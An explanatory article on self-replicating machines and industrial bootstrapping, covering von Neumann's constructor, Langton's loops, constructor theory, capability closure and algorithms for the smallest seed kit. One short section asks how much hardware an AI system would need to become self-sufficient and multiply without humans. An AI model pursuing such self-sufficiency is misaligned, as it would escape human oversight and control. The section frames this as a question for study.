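# Self-replicating machines and industrial bootstrapping: how small a starting kit can rebuild a full industry

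## What it means for machines to bootstrap an industry

A self-replicating machine is a machine or set of machines that makes a working copy of itself from what its surroundings supply. Industrial bootstrapping is a looser idea, in which a small kit of equipment builds more equipment, which builds still more, until there is a whole industry. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the theory of self-replicating machines a firm basis in the late 1940s and early 1950s by proving that such a machine is logically possible. Space engineers adopted the idea in the 1970s as a way around the cost of rockets. Economists study the related question of how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

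If someone can send only one crate of equipment to a place with ore and plenty of sunlight, and wants a full industry there some decades later, with mines, smelters, machine shops and power plants, the practical problem is to work out what the crate must contain.

A lathe seems sensible to include in a starting kit because it can cut parts for other machines. It needs metal bar, so the kit also needs a furnace, which in turn needs heat-proof brick and a power supply. The lathe's controller contains microchips, and a chip factory is far harder to pack than a lathe. Every item added to the kit has its own requirements. At some point the kit may be able to make everything it contains, but it is not obvious where that point lies or how much the kit would then weigh.

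Nobody has settled how small a starting kit can rebuild a full industry. NASA's report on a 1980 summer study of space automation described the minimum size of a fully autonomous self-replicating system as unknown. Forty years later, *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of the field, still called a general-purpose physical replicator that gathers all its own raw materials "a distant dream".

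### The basic terms

**Self-replication** always happens somewhere in particular. The definition in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, another chapter of the same history, covers a machine or manufacturing plant that can collect and process raw materials and make a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". The last clause carries much of the weight. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) expresses the same dependence in symbols. Let G be a function that takes a set of machines and a set of resources and returns the machines that result. A set of machines M₀ is self-replicating if there is some set of resources R₀ for which

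G(M₀, R₀) = M₀.

The starting resources, R₀, must not already include the machine that the process produces, so supplying a finished copy does not count as replication. But R₀ can be anything from sand to finished motors and circuit boards, so a report that a machine has copied itself means little unless we know what it started with. The formula also applies to the set of machines as a whole. A furnace, a lathe and a robot arm can satisfy it together even though none of them could make another of its own kind alone.

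*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) defines **bootstrapping** as using existing productive capacity to create more of it. This does not require copies. The book reports an example from the roboticist Charles Rosen, who in 1981 pointed to early lathes that could make parts for better lathes, which then made parts for even better ones. The purpose of the series was to produce better lathes, so the last was not a copy of the first.

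Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, plan a lunar industry that starts from equipment unable to replicate itself. They avoid calling it a "self-replicator", by which they mean a complete set of parts, kept together, that builds another complete set. No real industry works this way, since one site makes the chips, another makes the steel, and trucks run between them.

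The crate is what engineers call a **seed**, the starting set of machines and supplies that can produce the rest of a system. Freitas (1981) used the word for an initial 100-ton package that would grow into a factory on the Moon. In Freitas and Merkle's version, the seed lands, unpacks itself and spreads outward in a circle until the factory reaches a planned size. Engineers usually give a seed's size in tons because launch cost depends on mass. But mass is a poor guide to how hard the contents are to replace, since a ton of brick may be easier to make on site than a gram of microchip.

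A system has **closure** when it can make everything it is made of and everything it needs to run. Metzger and colleagues define closure for a lunar industry as needing nothing further from Earth to build replicas. They add that nearly full closure is vastly easier to reach than full closure, mostly because of electronics. A system can have closure of matter, energy, or information without having the others.

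**Doubling time** is the time a growing system takes to double its productive capacity. If capacity starts at C₀ and the doubling time is T, then after a time t the capacity is

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T).

If a plant and all its copies only make more copies, the doubling time T is the time one plant needs to build another. If they use half their capacity to make goods for sale, doubling takes longer.

### Copying, building anything, and depending on nothing

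Discussions of self-replicating machines tend to confuse three abilities: making a copy of oneself, making anything that someone can describe, and making everything one depends on. The confusion is easy because a living thing seems to have some of each. Ordinary objects show that something can have one of these abilities without having all three.

A sugar crystal on a string in a jar of syrup grows as sugar molecules settle on its surface in the pattern already there, and a fragment that breaks off can start another crystal. The crystal can only copy itself, and no instruction can make it grow into something else, such as a spoon. It also depends entirely on syrup that someone had to cook. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), von Neumann looked for a "nontrivial" definition of self-replication that would exclude crystal growth.

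That line is difficult to draw. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step under a fixed rule. Suppose each cell is either 0 or 1, and a 0 turns into a 1 whenever a neighbor is a 1. The ones spread without limit, but no 1 builds anything, because the grid's rule produces each new 1. Doubrovinski proposes a test for real self-reproduction that the spreading ones fail. The test is to interfere with parts of an object and see how that affects its reproduction. A self-reproducer has a part that acts as code and a part that acts as machine. Changing the code changes the offspring, but damaging the machine does not, since the offspring's machine is rebuilt from the code. Removing the machine stops the code from being copied.

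A desktop 3D printer can make any shape it has a file for, such as a vase or a gear, within the limits of its size and its plastic. But it cannot make another 3D printer, because it cannot print the motors, heater and circuit boards that a printer needs. According to *More Recent Developments*, which reviews the state of the art around 2020, printers could not make a whole robot unaided, including its electronics, actuators and power source.

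The ideal form of this ability is the **universal constructor**, a machine that can build any machine describable in terms of a given set of parts when it is given the description. The set of parts limits what it can build, and the printer's set is just lumps of plastic. Even a true universal constructor does not automatically reproduce. Doubrovinski notes that a constructor given its own description will build a second constructor, but the second one has no description and cannot build anything until someone gives it one. For reproduction to continue, something must also copy the description.

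An idealized village that grows its own food, cuts its own timber, smelts iron from a local bog and forges its own tools has closure, because it needs nothing from outside. (Real villages usually bought their salt and often their iron.) Yet its smith could not build a radio from drawings, and none of its hammers or plows can make another of itself. The village could use its spare output to furnish a second village like the first, or to build a better mill. Closure makes copying possible but not necessary, which is why Metzger and colleagues can say that their lunar industry might reach full closure and still never be a self-replicator, with each generation of machines making something more advanced than itself.

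Copying without closure is common too. Rabbits reproduce well but depend on grass, which depends on soil, which depends on many other organisms. An engineer can similarly build a replicator from a few ready-made units and scatter plenty more around it. According to *The Next Evolution*, this reduces the problem of closure, but such simple replicators can no longer build anything except themselves.

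If the starting kit will never be resupplied, the system must eventually achieve closure, though it doesn't need closure on the first day. Universal building would help greatly in getting there, provided the constructor's parts list contains only things the system can eventually make from ore. Self-copying mostly affects speed, but speed matters a great deal here.

### Six thousand years or twenty

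In June 1979, the NASA Advisory Council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to look for bolder ideas for the space program. Its Telefactors Working Group, which studied advanced automation, worked through an example that NASA later printed in the report on the 1980 study. The task was to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, for power satellites with a total capacity of 500 gigawatts, starting with 100 tons of equipment on the lunar surface at an estimated cost of $1 billion. The job would take 6,000 years if the equipment could only make solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also make more of itself from lunar material and sunlight.

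The plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of cells because it makes only about 167 tons a year. That is a bit more than one and a half times its own mass, which is respectable for a factory but far too little for the task.

Now suppose the plant copies itself first and makes cells later. It builds a second plant in 18 months, both then build another, and so on. After eleven doublings, or sixteen and a half years, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 plants. All of them then switch to solar cells. At 167 tons each, they produce about 341,000 tons a year and reach a million tons in just under three years. The whole process takes roughly 19.4 years, which agrees with the working group's figure.

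The result depends less on the 18-month figure than one might expect. The table shows the same calculation for slower and faster plants, each with the number of doublings that finishes the job soonest.

| Time a plant needs to copy itself | Doublings before the switch | Plants at the switch | Total time for a million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 4,096 | 13.5 years |
| 18 months | 11 | 2,048 | 19.4 years |
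| 3 years | 10 | 1,024 | 36 years |
| 10 years | 9 | 512 | 102 years |
| It cannot | 0 | 1 | 6,000 years |

A plant that takes ten years to copy itself still finishes almost sixty times sooner than one that cannot copy itself. Some designers of the period hoped for much faster copying than any in the table. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-ton lunar installation whose machine shop would duplicate the entire installation in 90 days. At that rate, one installation would become more than 4,000 in about three years.

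These calculations are theoretical. They assume that every copy works as well as the original, that nothing breaks down for long, and that ore and building sites never run short. They also assume full closure, which is probably the most fragile assumption. In the 18-month case, the Moon ends up with 204,800 tons of machinery, of which rockets carried 100. Suppose that one percent of each new plant, or one ton of chips and other fine parts, had to come from Earth. Imports would then grow exponentially along with the number of plants, and the 2,047 copies would need 2,047 tons, about twenty times the original shipment. Metzger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their own lunar industry, where the computer chips alone become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

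Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, found the argument persuasive. In a September 1979 speech, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, he said that reaching self-sufficiency in space by ordinary means would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he credited the physicist Freeman Dyson with a way around this. A hundred tons of replicating machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year. Frosch thought the development could be done in about a decade, which was far too hopeful. The working group was more careful about what kind of machinery was needed. It thought a largely automated collection of different machines might be enough, as long as the collection as a whole could grow exponentially, and it advised NASA to "identify minimum feasible systems of this type".

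### Why the question comes up for AI

Plans for lunar industry treat knowledge as the easy part. Metzger and colleagues expect technologists on Earth to supply it, so the Moon need not reinvent metallurgy, but every early machine has to be launched by rocket. *More Recent Developments* recounts that the physicist Frank Tipler likewise argued in 1980 that a universal constructor sent to another star would never go out of date, because its owners could radio it designs for the latest devices. An AI system might know how to run mines, foundries and chip plants before it controls any. The question would then be how much hardware it needs, and of what kind, before it can build the rest. The answer bears on whether there could be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and multiply themselves if no humans were left.

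## Von Neumann's universal constructor

A starting kit can grow into an industry only if machines can make other machines at least as capable as themselves. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) pointed out that it seems evident both that they can and that they cannot. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of it, plus rules for doing the work, which suggests that each generation must be simpler than the last. Yet organisms routinely produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become far more complicated.

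*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* appeared nine years after von Neumann's death. His colleague Arthur Burks assembled it from von Neumann's 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois and an unfinished manuscript from 1952 and 1953. Burks also completed the design of the constructor.

Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only make simpler machines, while machines above it can make their equals or betters, and the process can become "explosive". He used "complexity" to mean the difficulty of what an object can do, and admitted that he could not measure it. He expected a threshold even on the crudest measure, counting parts. He guessed that it was "in the millions" of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he offered no calculation. Exact versions of the idea came only later. If he was right, a starting kit below the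 threshold will deteriorate however much ore surrounds it.

### A machine among loose parts

Von Neumann's first model is a machine floating on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose, drifting parts. Burks called it the kinematic model because it deals with movement. In talks to a few friends in 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One fires if either of two inputs is active, another fires only if both are, a third fires if the first is active and the second is not, and the fourth emits signals by itself. The other four are a rigid girder, a welder, a cutter and a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when a signal reaches it.

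To join two girders, the machine places one muscle between their ends and another between an end and the welder. The muscles contract and pull the two ends and the welder together, and the welder fuses the girders. The machine identifies parts by touch. When something bumps against its two probes, the machine tries sending a signal through it. A signal part transmits the signal, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. The machine's instructions are also made of these parts, as a long chain of girders in which a side piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0.

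How hard it is to explain self-replication depends on the parts the machine is built from. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain, and if they are atoms, the chemistry obscures the question. Von Neumann used common sense to choose parts between these extremes. He acknowledged that he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how anyone could make muscles and girders out of real matter.

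The model was still awkward because a proof would have to track how every piece moves, turns and lines up. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a cellular automaton instead. Von Neumann chose an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbors. Only signals move. Some states act as wires and some as junctions, and empty space consists of inert cells, which the right sequence of pulses can turn into working ones. To build something, the machine extends a path of active cells, called its constructing arm, into empty space, sets the target cells one at a time, and withdraws the arm.

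The grid eliminated most of the geometry. It also eliminated the need to search for parts, because every empty cell can become any component.

### Using the description twice

The design has the same logic in both models. It consists of three machines and a tape. The constructor, A, can build any machine X if it has a tape that describes X, written φ(X). The copier, B, can duplicate any tape. The controller, C, makes the other two work in the right order:

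1. C sets B to work, and B makes copies of φ(X).
2. C gives one copy to A, which builds X and uses up that copy.
3. C attaches another copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

So A + B + C, given φ(X), produces X with its own copy of φ(X). Nothing prevents X from being A + B + C itself. In that case

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

Von Neumann stressed that this is not circular, because he had specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose this one. In his version, B uses up the original tape and makes two copies. A consumes one copy and the offspring gets the other, so the parent has none left. Burks noted that if B makes three copies, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

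The tape describes the three machines but not itself. It could hardly describe itself too, because a description is always bigger than the machine it describes. In the grid, a machine that fits in a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high occupies at most αβ cells. By von Neumann's count, its description takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, since it needs a number for the state of each cell, six more numbers for size and position, and punctuation marks between them. If the tape also had to describe itself, it would need a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on forever.

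Copying the tape stops this regress. A follows the tape as instructions to build the offspring's machinery, and B duplicates the same tape for the offspring as a string of symbols. B copies the symbols one at a time without interpreting them, so a copier of fixed size can handle a tape of any length.

An English sentence can do the same trick:

Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

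Anyone who follows this instruction will print the whole line again. The words outside the quotation marks correspond to the machine, and the words inside correspond to the tape. The person uses the quoted words once to produce the new machine and once to produce the new tape.

Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a description on a tape instead of examining its own structure. He argued that examining a working machine means sending signals into its cells and watching the response, which could activate parts of the machine and change it. A tape is inert, so a copier can read it safely. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

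Living cells turned out to follow much the same plan, which von Neumann had worked out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Freitas and Merkle report a comparison in which the constructor corresponds to ribosomes, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the tape to DNA itself.

### How offspring can outdo their parents

Suppose that the tape also describes some further machine, D, which has nothing to do with reproduction. Then

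(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The parent had no D, but its offspring and every later generation will. For an industrial kit, D might be a solar-cell press or a better furnace. The same core could make a new product whenever someone supplied a new tape.

In this example a designer had to write D onto the tape. Von Neumann also considered what happens when one element changes at random. A change to A, B or C in the parent usually stops it from reproducing properly, and the tape carries no record of the change. A change to the part of the tape that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. But if the change falls in the description of D, the offspring has a slightly different machine, D′, and passes it on through its tape. Changes can therefore accumulate without disturbing the machinery of reproduction. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter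 in the history of the field cited earlier, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought von Neumann's main insight into evolution was that organisms can become more complex by extending their genetic instructions, without having to redesign their basic biochemistry.

This shows that complexity can grow from one generation to the next, but not that it will. Von Neumann listed five questions, about computing, construction, universal construction, self-reproduction and evolution, and expected a firm yes to the first four. He did not commit to an answer on evolution because nobody had exactly defined what it means for a machine to become more efficient. The versions built in grids evolve badly because almost any random change breaks them. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, attributes this to the implementations rather than the scheme itself. The genetic code has 64 three-letter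 words for only 20 amino acids, so many copying errors do no harm, and a designer could build similar redundancy into an artificial code. An industry would depend on such tolerance of random errors less than an organism does, because engineers could write its new tapes deliberately.

### The proof and its assumptions

Von Neumann and Burks established that there is a finite pattern of cells in the 29-state grid that can build any finite, initially inactive pattern from its description. This ability is called **constructional universality**, and a pattern that has it is a universal constructor. With a copier and its own description, the constructor produces a working copy of itself. Von Neumann did not claim that his design was the smallest or the best.

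The constructor builds its offspring "initially inactive" so that half-finished pieces do not start to act, then starts it with a single pulse. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the researcher Barry McMullin that this restriction also hides a difficulty. What counts as universal depends on the set of machines in question, and it takes work to ensure that the constructor belongs to the set it can build. A desktop 3D printer does not, because it cannot print its own motors.

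The other assumptions are more generous. Parts are always available in unlimited numbers. The model ignores energy, though von Neumann meant to add a battery to his list of parts later. Nothing wears out, but *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design cannot repair damage from outside. Every cell follows its rule without error.

One version of the scheme can relax the last of these assumptions by using redundant parts, but only if the parts are already fairly reliable. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) implements von Neumann's scheme in a network of simple units, each of which switches on when a sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Norton proved that if each unit has at most k inputs and gives the wrong output with probability ε, running enough copies of every unit protects the process when ε is below 1/(2ek), where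 e is about 2.718. With ten inputs, that is an error rate of about 1.8 percent. Above 1/(2k), or 5 percent in this example, adding copies does not help, and a unit that should switch on when any of its k inputs is on will almost certainly fail.

### How large the machine has to be

In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny put the size of von Neumann's design at about 200,000 cells, including the tape, which was far beyond the computers of the time. Forty years later, Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento produced the first working version, using three extra cell states. At a thousand steps per second it would have taken two years to make one copy, so they published it without having seen it reproduce. Faster simulation methods have since cut that time to minutes. William Buckley produced a version with the original 29 states in 2008, and he and Adam Goucher produced a much more compact one with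 32 states in 2012.

| Design | States per cell | Cells in the machine | Cells in the tape | Steps to make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

Most of each design is tape. Between 1995 and 2012 the 32-state replicator shrank from about 152,000 cells to 13,000, and nearly all of the reduction came from writing the description more compactly. All three designs are well below von Neumann's guess of millions of parts, but this doesn't quite refute him, because a grid cell isn't comparable to a part such as a muscle or a welder.

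A replicator's size depends heavily on what its environment does, and a designer can nearly always make the replicator smaller by moving some of its work into the environment. Edgar Codd showed in 1968 that eight states per cell were enough for a universal constructor, but a working version of his machine, finished in 2009, fills 283 million cells. John Devore adjusted Codd's rules slightly and reduced the machine to under 95,000 cells. Norton's smallest constructor has 143 records of 26 bits each, not counting its tape. It is this small partly because the fixed network around it provides moving read and write heads, and commands for erasing a region and handing over control.

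### Langton's loops

Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, argued that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary, and demonstrated this with a self-reproducing pattern of only 86 cells in an eight-state grid.

The pattern is a small square loop with an arm, and a short train of signals runs around inside it. At the base of the arm, the signals split into two copies. One copy continues around the loop, while the other goes down the arm and makes its tip grow forward or turn left. After four sides the arm runs into itself and closes, forming a second loop with the signals already inside.

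The loop therefore has no universal constructor and can only make more loops, but it still uses its description twice, as instructions at the tip of the arm and as data to be copied where the signals split. Giving up universality made the replicator about 150 times smaller than Goucher and Buckley's, though this figure overstates the gain because Langton altered Codd's rules to suit the loop.

A system that can perform any computation does not necessarily support self-replication. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a one-dimensional grid that can run any computer program but in which no active pattern can multiply without limit. Its computing elements travel along the line and mark the cells they pass. An element halts when it meets another or enters another's marked territory, so neighboring elements cannot pass information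 to each other. A replicator must be able to act on the space outside itself, which the ability to compute does not guarantee.

### Constructor theory

Von Neumann and Langton both chose the laws of their cellular automata. Their results therefore cannot rebut the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had argued that accurate self-reproduction would need laws of physics tailored to it. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) tried to rebut his argument for the actual laws of physics.

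The physicist David Deutsch's constructor theory expresses physical laws as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. A **task** is a transformation with specified inputs and outputs, such as turning ore into steel. A **constructor** is anything that performs a task and keeps the ability to do it again, as catalysts and robots approximately do. A task is possible if the laws of physics allow a constructor to perform it to any accuracy short of perfection.

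Marletto then assumes laws of physics that contain no ready-made design. Under these laws, the only natural resources are simple materials and simple reactions of limited accuracy, which never produce a good constructor for a complicated task on their own. Since no natural process makes cars, a factory that makes them accurately must break the job into smaller and smaller steps until it reaches things that happen by themselves, such as aluminum oxidizing in air. The factory must therefore contain a recipe for cars and general machinery that follows it step by step.

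A factory's machinery and recipe both wear out and must eventually be replaced. The factory can rebuild its machinery by following the recipe, but if it needed a second recipe to make the first, the second would need a third, and so on without end. It therefore has to copy the recipe one symbol at a time, without interpreting it. Errors will occur, and correcting them requires distinct symbols with gaps between the allowed values, because on a continuous scale an error could not be told apart from a legitimate value. A self-reproducer has to do all of this itself, which leads to von Neumann's scheme.

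Marletto's conclusion is stronger than von Neumann's in one respect, because he found an arrangement that works, while she argues that any highly accurate self-reproducer must have it. She also argues that the laws of physics need only allow digital information, given enough time and energy. Her argument's weak point is its premise about what nature supplies, which describes the early Earth well enough but doesn't fit a machine supplied with ready-made motors.

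Maintenance, in Marletto's sense, means producing a new recipe and new machinery before the old ones fail, so a factory meant to run indefinitely without outside help needs almost the same abilities as one that copies itself.

Constructor theory remains a proposal. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) review experiments that bear on its principles for information and heat, but they describe tests of the part about life as speculative. They also use "universal constructor" to mean a more capable machine than von Neumann's, one that can be programmed to perform every physically possible task, and they only assume that our universe allows one.

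### From logic to engineering

Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to make its equal. Engineers can also borrow his practice of keeping the instructions separate from the machinery, in a form that a simple device can copy. But proving that self-replication is possible does not establish the mass, time or cost it would require. Neither the cell counts of the grid designs nor Marletto's argument can be used to determine whether a lunar seed would weigh 100 tons or a million.

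A kit could also work without being a universal constructor. McMullin, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, calls universality absurd overkill for replication alone. A growing industry has to make only the machines on its own list and whatever the next stage requires, which is far less than everything that can be described.

The larger gap is that the kinematic machine cannot make its own parts. It catches a ready-made muscle, recognizes it and welds it into place. On the Moon, the kit would have to make the muscle, the welder and the signal parts from rock, and supply the energy to do so.

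## How a starting set is defined and how small it can be

To check whether a kit can make its own parts, the tools that make those parts, and so on back to the ore, a designer needs a list of rules stating which items can together make another item. For example, a furnace and a mold together might make a lathe. The rules list only items that someone would have to bring or build, leaving out ore, sunlight and anything else the site supplies.

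### Capability closure

Suppose S is the set of items in the crate. Apply every rule whose inputs are in the set, add whatever those rules make, and repeat with the larger set until a round adds nothing new. The **capability closure** of S, written cl(S), is the set at the end of this process. In symbols,

S₀ = S

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ plus the outputs of every rule whose inputs all lie in Sᵢ

and cl(S) is the first Sᵢ that equals Sᵢ₊₁. The process has to end, since each round except the last adds at least one item and the list of items is finite. Biologists run the same calculation on the chemistry of cells. Ghassemi Nedjad, Bolteau and colleagues (2025), in *Seed2LP*, define the "scope" of a set of nutrients as all the compounds that a cell's reactions can reach from them.

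Capability closure has three properties:

- S ⊆ cl(S). The closure contains the start, because no step removes anything.
- If S ⊆ T, then cl(S) ⊆ cl(T). A larger start never yields less, because an extra item cannot stop a rule from working.
- cl(cl(S)) = cl(S). A second pass adds nothing, because the first continued until no rule could add anything.

The second property is an idealization, because in a real factory an extra machine might take power from the others or contaminate what they make. The calculation also ignores quantities and rates, so it treats bolts as available even if the kit can make only one a year.

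A seed is a set whose capability closure contains everything on the list. By the second property, adding an item to a seed gives another seed, so the interesting seeds are the minimal ones, which stop being seeds if they lose any item. Minimal seeds can differ in size. Ghassemi Nedjad and colleagues point out that {A, B} and {B, C, D} could both be minimal seeds, but a search for the fewest items would find only {A, B}.

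Every item packed in the starting set S belongs to cl(S), even if no rule makes it. Any item on the list that no rule makes must be in every seed, and the kit cannot replace it when it wears out. So a kit can reach everything on the list and still lack closure in the engineer's sense, which also requires that the kit be able to make each item.

### A worked example with five tools

Take an industry of five tools: a furnace F, a mold C, a lathe L, a motor M and a robot arm R. It has four rules:

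- F + C → L
- F + L → M
- L + M → R
- L + R → F and C

Tools survive being used, so the furnace that helps to make a lathe is still there afterward.

No single tool is a seed, because every rule needs two inputs. Of the ten possible pairs, six (FM, FR, CL, CM, CR and MR) match no rule and so produce nothing, and the other four are all seeds.

| Starting set | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Round 3 adds | Result |
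|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, C | L | M | R | Everything |
| F, L | M | R | C | Everything |
| L, M | R | F, C | – | Everything |
| L, R | F, C | M | – | Everything |
| C, M, R | – | – | – | Nothing new |
| C, M, R, L | F | – | – | Everything |

The kit with C, M and R has more tools than any of the four pairs, but it cannot make any new ones. With a lathe added, it makes a furnace in the first round and the industry is complete. Adding a furnace instead also works, since F and C make a lathe. Of the ten possible sets of three tools, the only other failure is F, M and R, which also lacks a lathe. Which tools a kit contains therefore matters more than how many it has, and adding a single tool can be enough to make a failed kit work.

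Which starting set is smallest also depends on whether we measure size by number of tools or by weight. Suppose the furnace weighs five tons, the lathe two tons and the motor 50 kilograms. The pairs FL and LM each contain two tools, but FL weighs seven tons and LM just over two.

### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, studied a related question about single machines, which is whether a machine's descendants can go on reproducing or become less capable with each generation. Their generation theory defines von Neumann's threshold exactly. It counts robots, bacteria and software as machines. A machine x works on a resource r and produces an outcome y, written y = G(x, r), and y may or may not be another machine.

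A machine's **generation rank** measures how many further generations of machines it can start. Let M₀ be the set of all machines. M₁ contains the machines that can make at least one machine in M₀, M₂ contains those that can make at least one machine in M₁, and so on. Each set is contained in the one before. If the sets stop shrinking at M_ρ, ρ is called the threshold, and a machine's rank is the highest i, up to ρ, for which it belongs to Mᵢ.

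For example, suppose a lathe can make a stamping press, the press can make hammers, and a hammer can't make any machine. The hammer has rank 0, the press rank 1 and the lathe rank 2. If the lathe can also make another lathe, the sets stop shrinking at M₂, the threshold is 2, and the lathe meets it. If it can't, M₃ is empty, the threshold is 3, and reproduction ends with the hammers. Kabamba and colleagues proved that, in general, a machine at the threshold can have offspring of equal rank, but a machine below it has only offspring of lower rank, and later generations never regain the lost rank.

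If the list of possible machines is finite, an endless line of descent must repeat some machine. So a machine meets the threshold if its line of descent can lead to a loop, in which some machine eventually produces another of its own kind. The threshold depends on which machines can make which, not on how many parts they have, and a simple machine can meet it if its surroundings supply complex enough resources.

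Kabamba and his coauthors derived two other thresholds from rank: the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the shortest description of such a machine in a given language. They tested the theory on a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and assembles another arm. Reproduction succeeds if each part ends up within a set tolerance. Small errors in one arm grew larger in the next, until the process failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction continued. The calculated thresholds correctly predicted both outcomes. Many real lists may therefore need to include measuring instruments, which a designer who thinks only about shaping metal could easily forget.

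### Algorithms for finding seeds

Every kilogram sent into space requires another 80 kilograms at launch, according to Menezes and Kabamba (2008) in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*. They therefore developed three algorithms to calculate the cheapest seed for a robot colony, counting both the robots and the supplies they work on. Each algorithm makes weaker assumptions than the one before.

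The first algorithm assumes that some single machine can eventually produce all the others. It removes every machine that cannot make a machine, then every machine that could make only those, and continues until no more can be removed. It then picks one of the remaining machines. Menezes and Kabamba applied it to a robot built from LEGO Mindstorms kits by Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian. The robot assembles a copy of itself at a series of small stations. Menezes and Kabamba counted nine machines, including half-finished assemblies, and the algorithm chose the finished prototype robot, together with a plentiful supply of ready-made components.

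That answer depends on a step that is in their list but missing from the matrix they gave the algorithm. In this step, a robot fitted with a gripper becomes the plain prototype again. If the step is included, both robots remain after the removals, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them, and the threshold falls from 3 to 2.

The first algorithm fails on an aquarium for a different reason. Algae need the carbon dioxide that aerobic bacteria make from waste, and the bacteria need the oxygen that algae make. Neither can start the tank alone, so the seed must contain both.

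The second algorithm allows several starting machines. It works out everything each machine can lead to, takes the machines that lead to the most, and compares the smallest set of supplies each of them needs. It then removes everything they can produce and repeats the process on what is left. Menezes and Kabamba tried it on the LEGO robot after adding rechargeable batteries and a charger to the list. The seed that needed the fewest supplies was the robot with the gripper, plus the charger. The robot with the gripper needs eight kinds of supply, one fewer than the plain prototype.

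The second algorithm works only if no machine needs one of its descendants, however many generations removed, as a supply for making that same descendant. The third drops most of this restriction by adding such descendants to the seed. One of its test cases is the set of atmospheric reactions through which chlorine breaks down ozone, where five groups of chemicals turn into one another. As with the five tools, the size of the seed depends on the starting item. The seed needs three of the five groups if we start with ozone, but only one if we start with chlorine and oxygen molecules, which count as a single group.

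Menezes and Kabamba say that the third algorithm finds the cheapest seed in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds only if the machines fall into families with no members in common and no machine is an ingredient of the resource that directly makes it. Menezes and Kabamba left quantities and deadlines for later work, and noted that a deadline might require a larger seed.

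### Why exhaustive search becomes impossible

Gitik (2018), in *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem*, gave a solution that works for any finite system. It also allows several machines to cooperate in making several others, as real machines do. Draw a point for every possible subset of the machines, and an arrow from one subset to another if the first can produce the second from available resources. The seeds are all the points from which some path of arrows leads to the complete set. The cost of a path is

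Cost = U + T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ

where U is the cost of transporting the starting set and each T is the cost of one production step. The best seed is at the start of the cheapest path. It isn't always the lightest one, because a very small kit may need many expensive steps. Gitik also points out that some systems have no seed smaller than the whole system.

The method is hard to scale because a system of n machines has 2ⁿ subsets. The five tools have 32, few enough to check by hand, and 18 of them are seeds. The nine LEGO machines have 512 subsets, and 300 machines would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method also requires a list of what each subset of machines would make from each subset of resources. For the LEGO robot, with nine machines and nine resources, that list has 262,144 entries.

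Short rules such as F + C → L avoid the huge table, and a computer can use them to find the closure of any kit quickly. But finding the smallest kit is still hard. *Hardness and Approximability of the Inverse Scope Problem* (2008) showed that finding the fewest starting compounds for a chosen set of products is NP-hard, even in networks without loops, so no known polynomial-time method solves every case.

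NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and real networks are often easier. Ghassemi Nedjad and colleagues searched for seeds in models of the metabolism of 107 organisms. Their fastest method, which looked for sets from which nothing could be removed rather than for the smallest set, found 1,000 for every organism within 45 minutes. For *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium whose model has 888 compounds and 1,015 reactions, it found 2,000 seeds in six seconds on a laptop. However, only 381 of those could support growth when every compound also had to be made as fast as it was used. Building that requirement into the search increased the time for 2,000 seeds to eight days on a computing cluster. So most seeds that satisfy a list of rules may still fail when quantities are taken into account.

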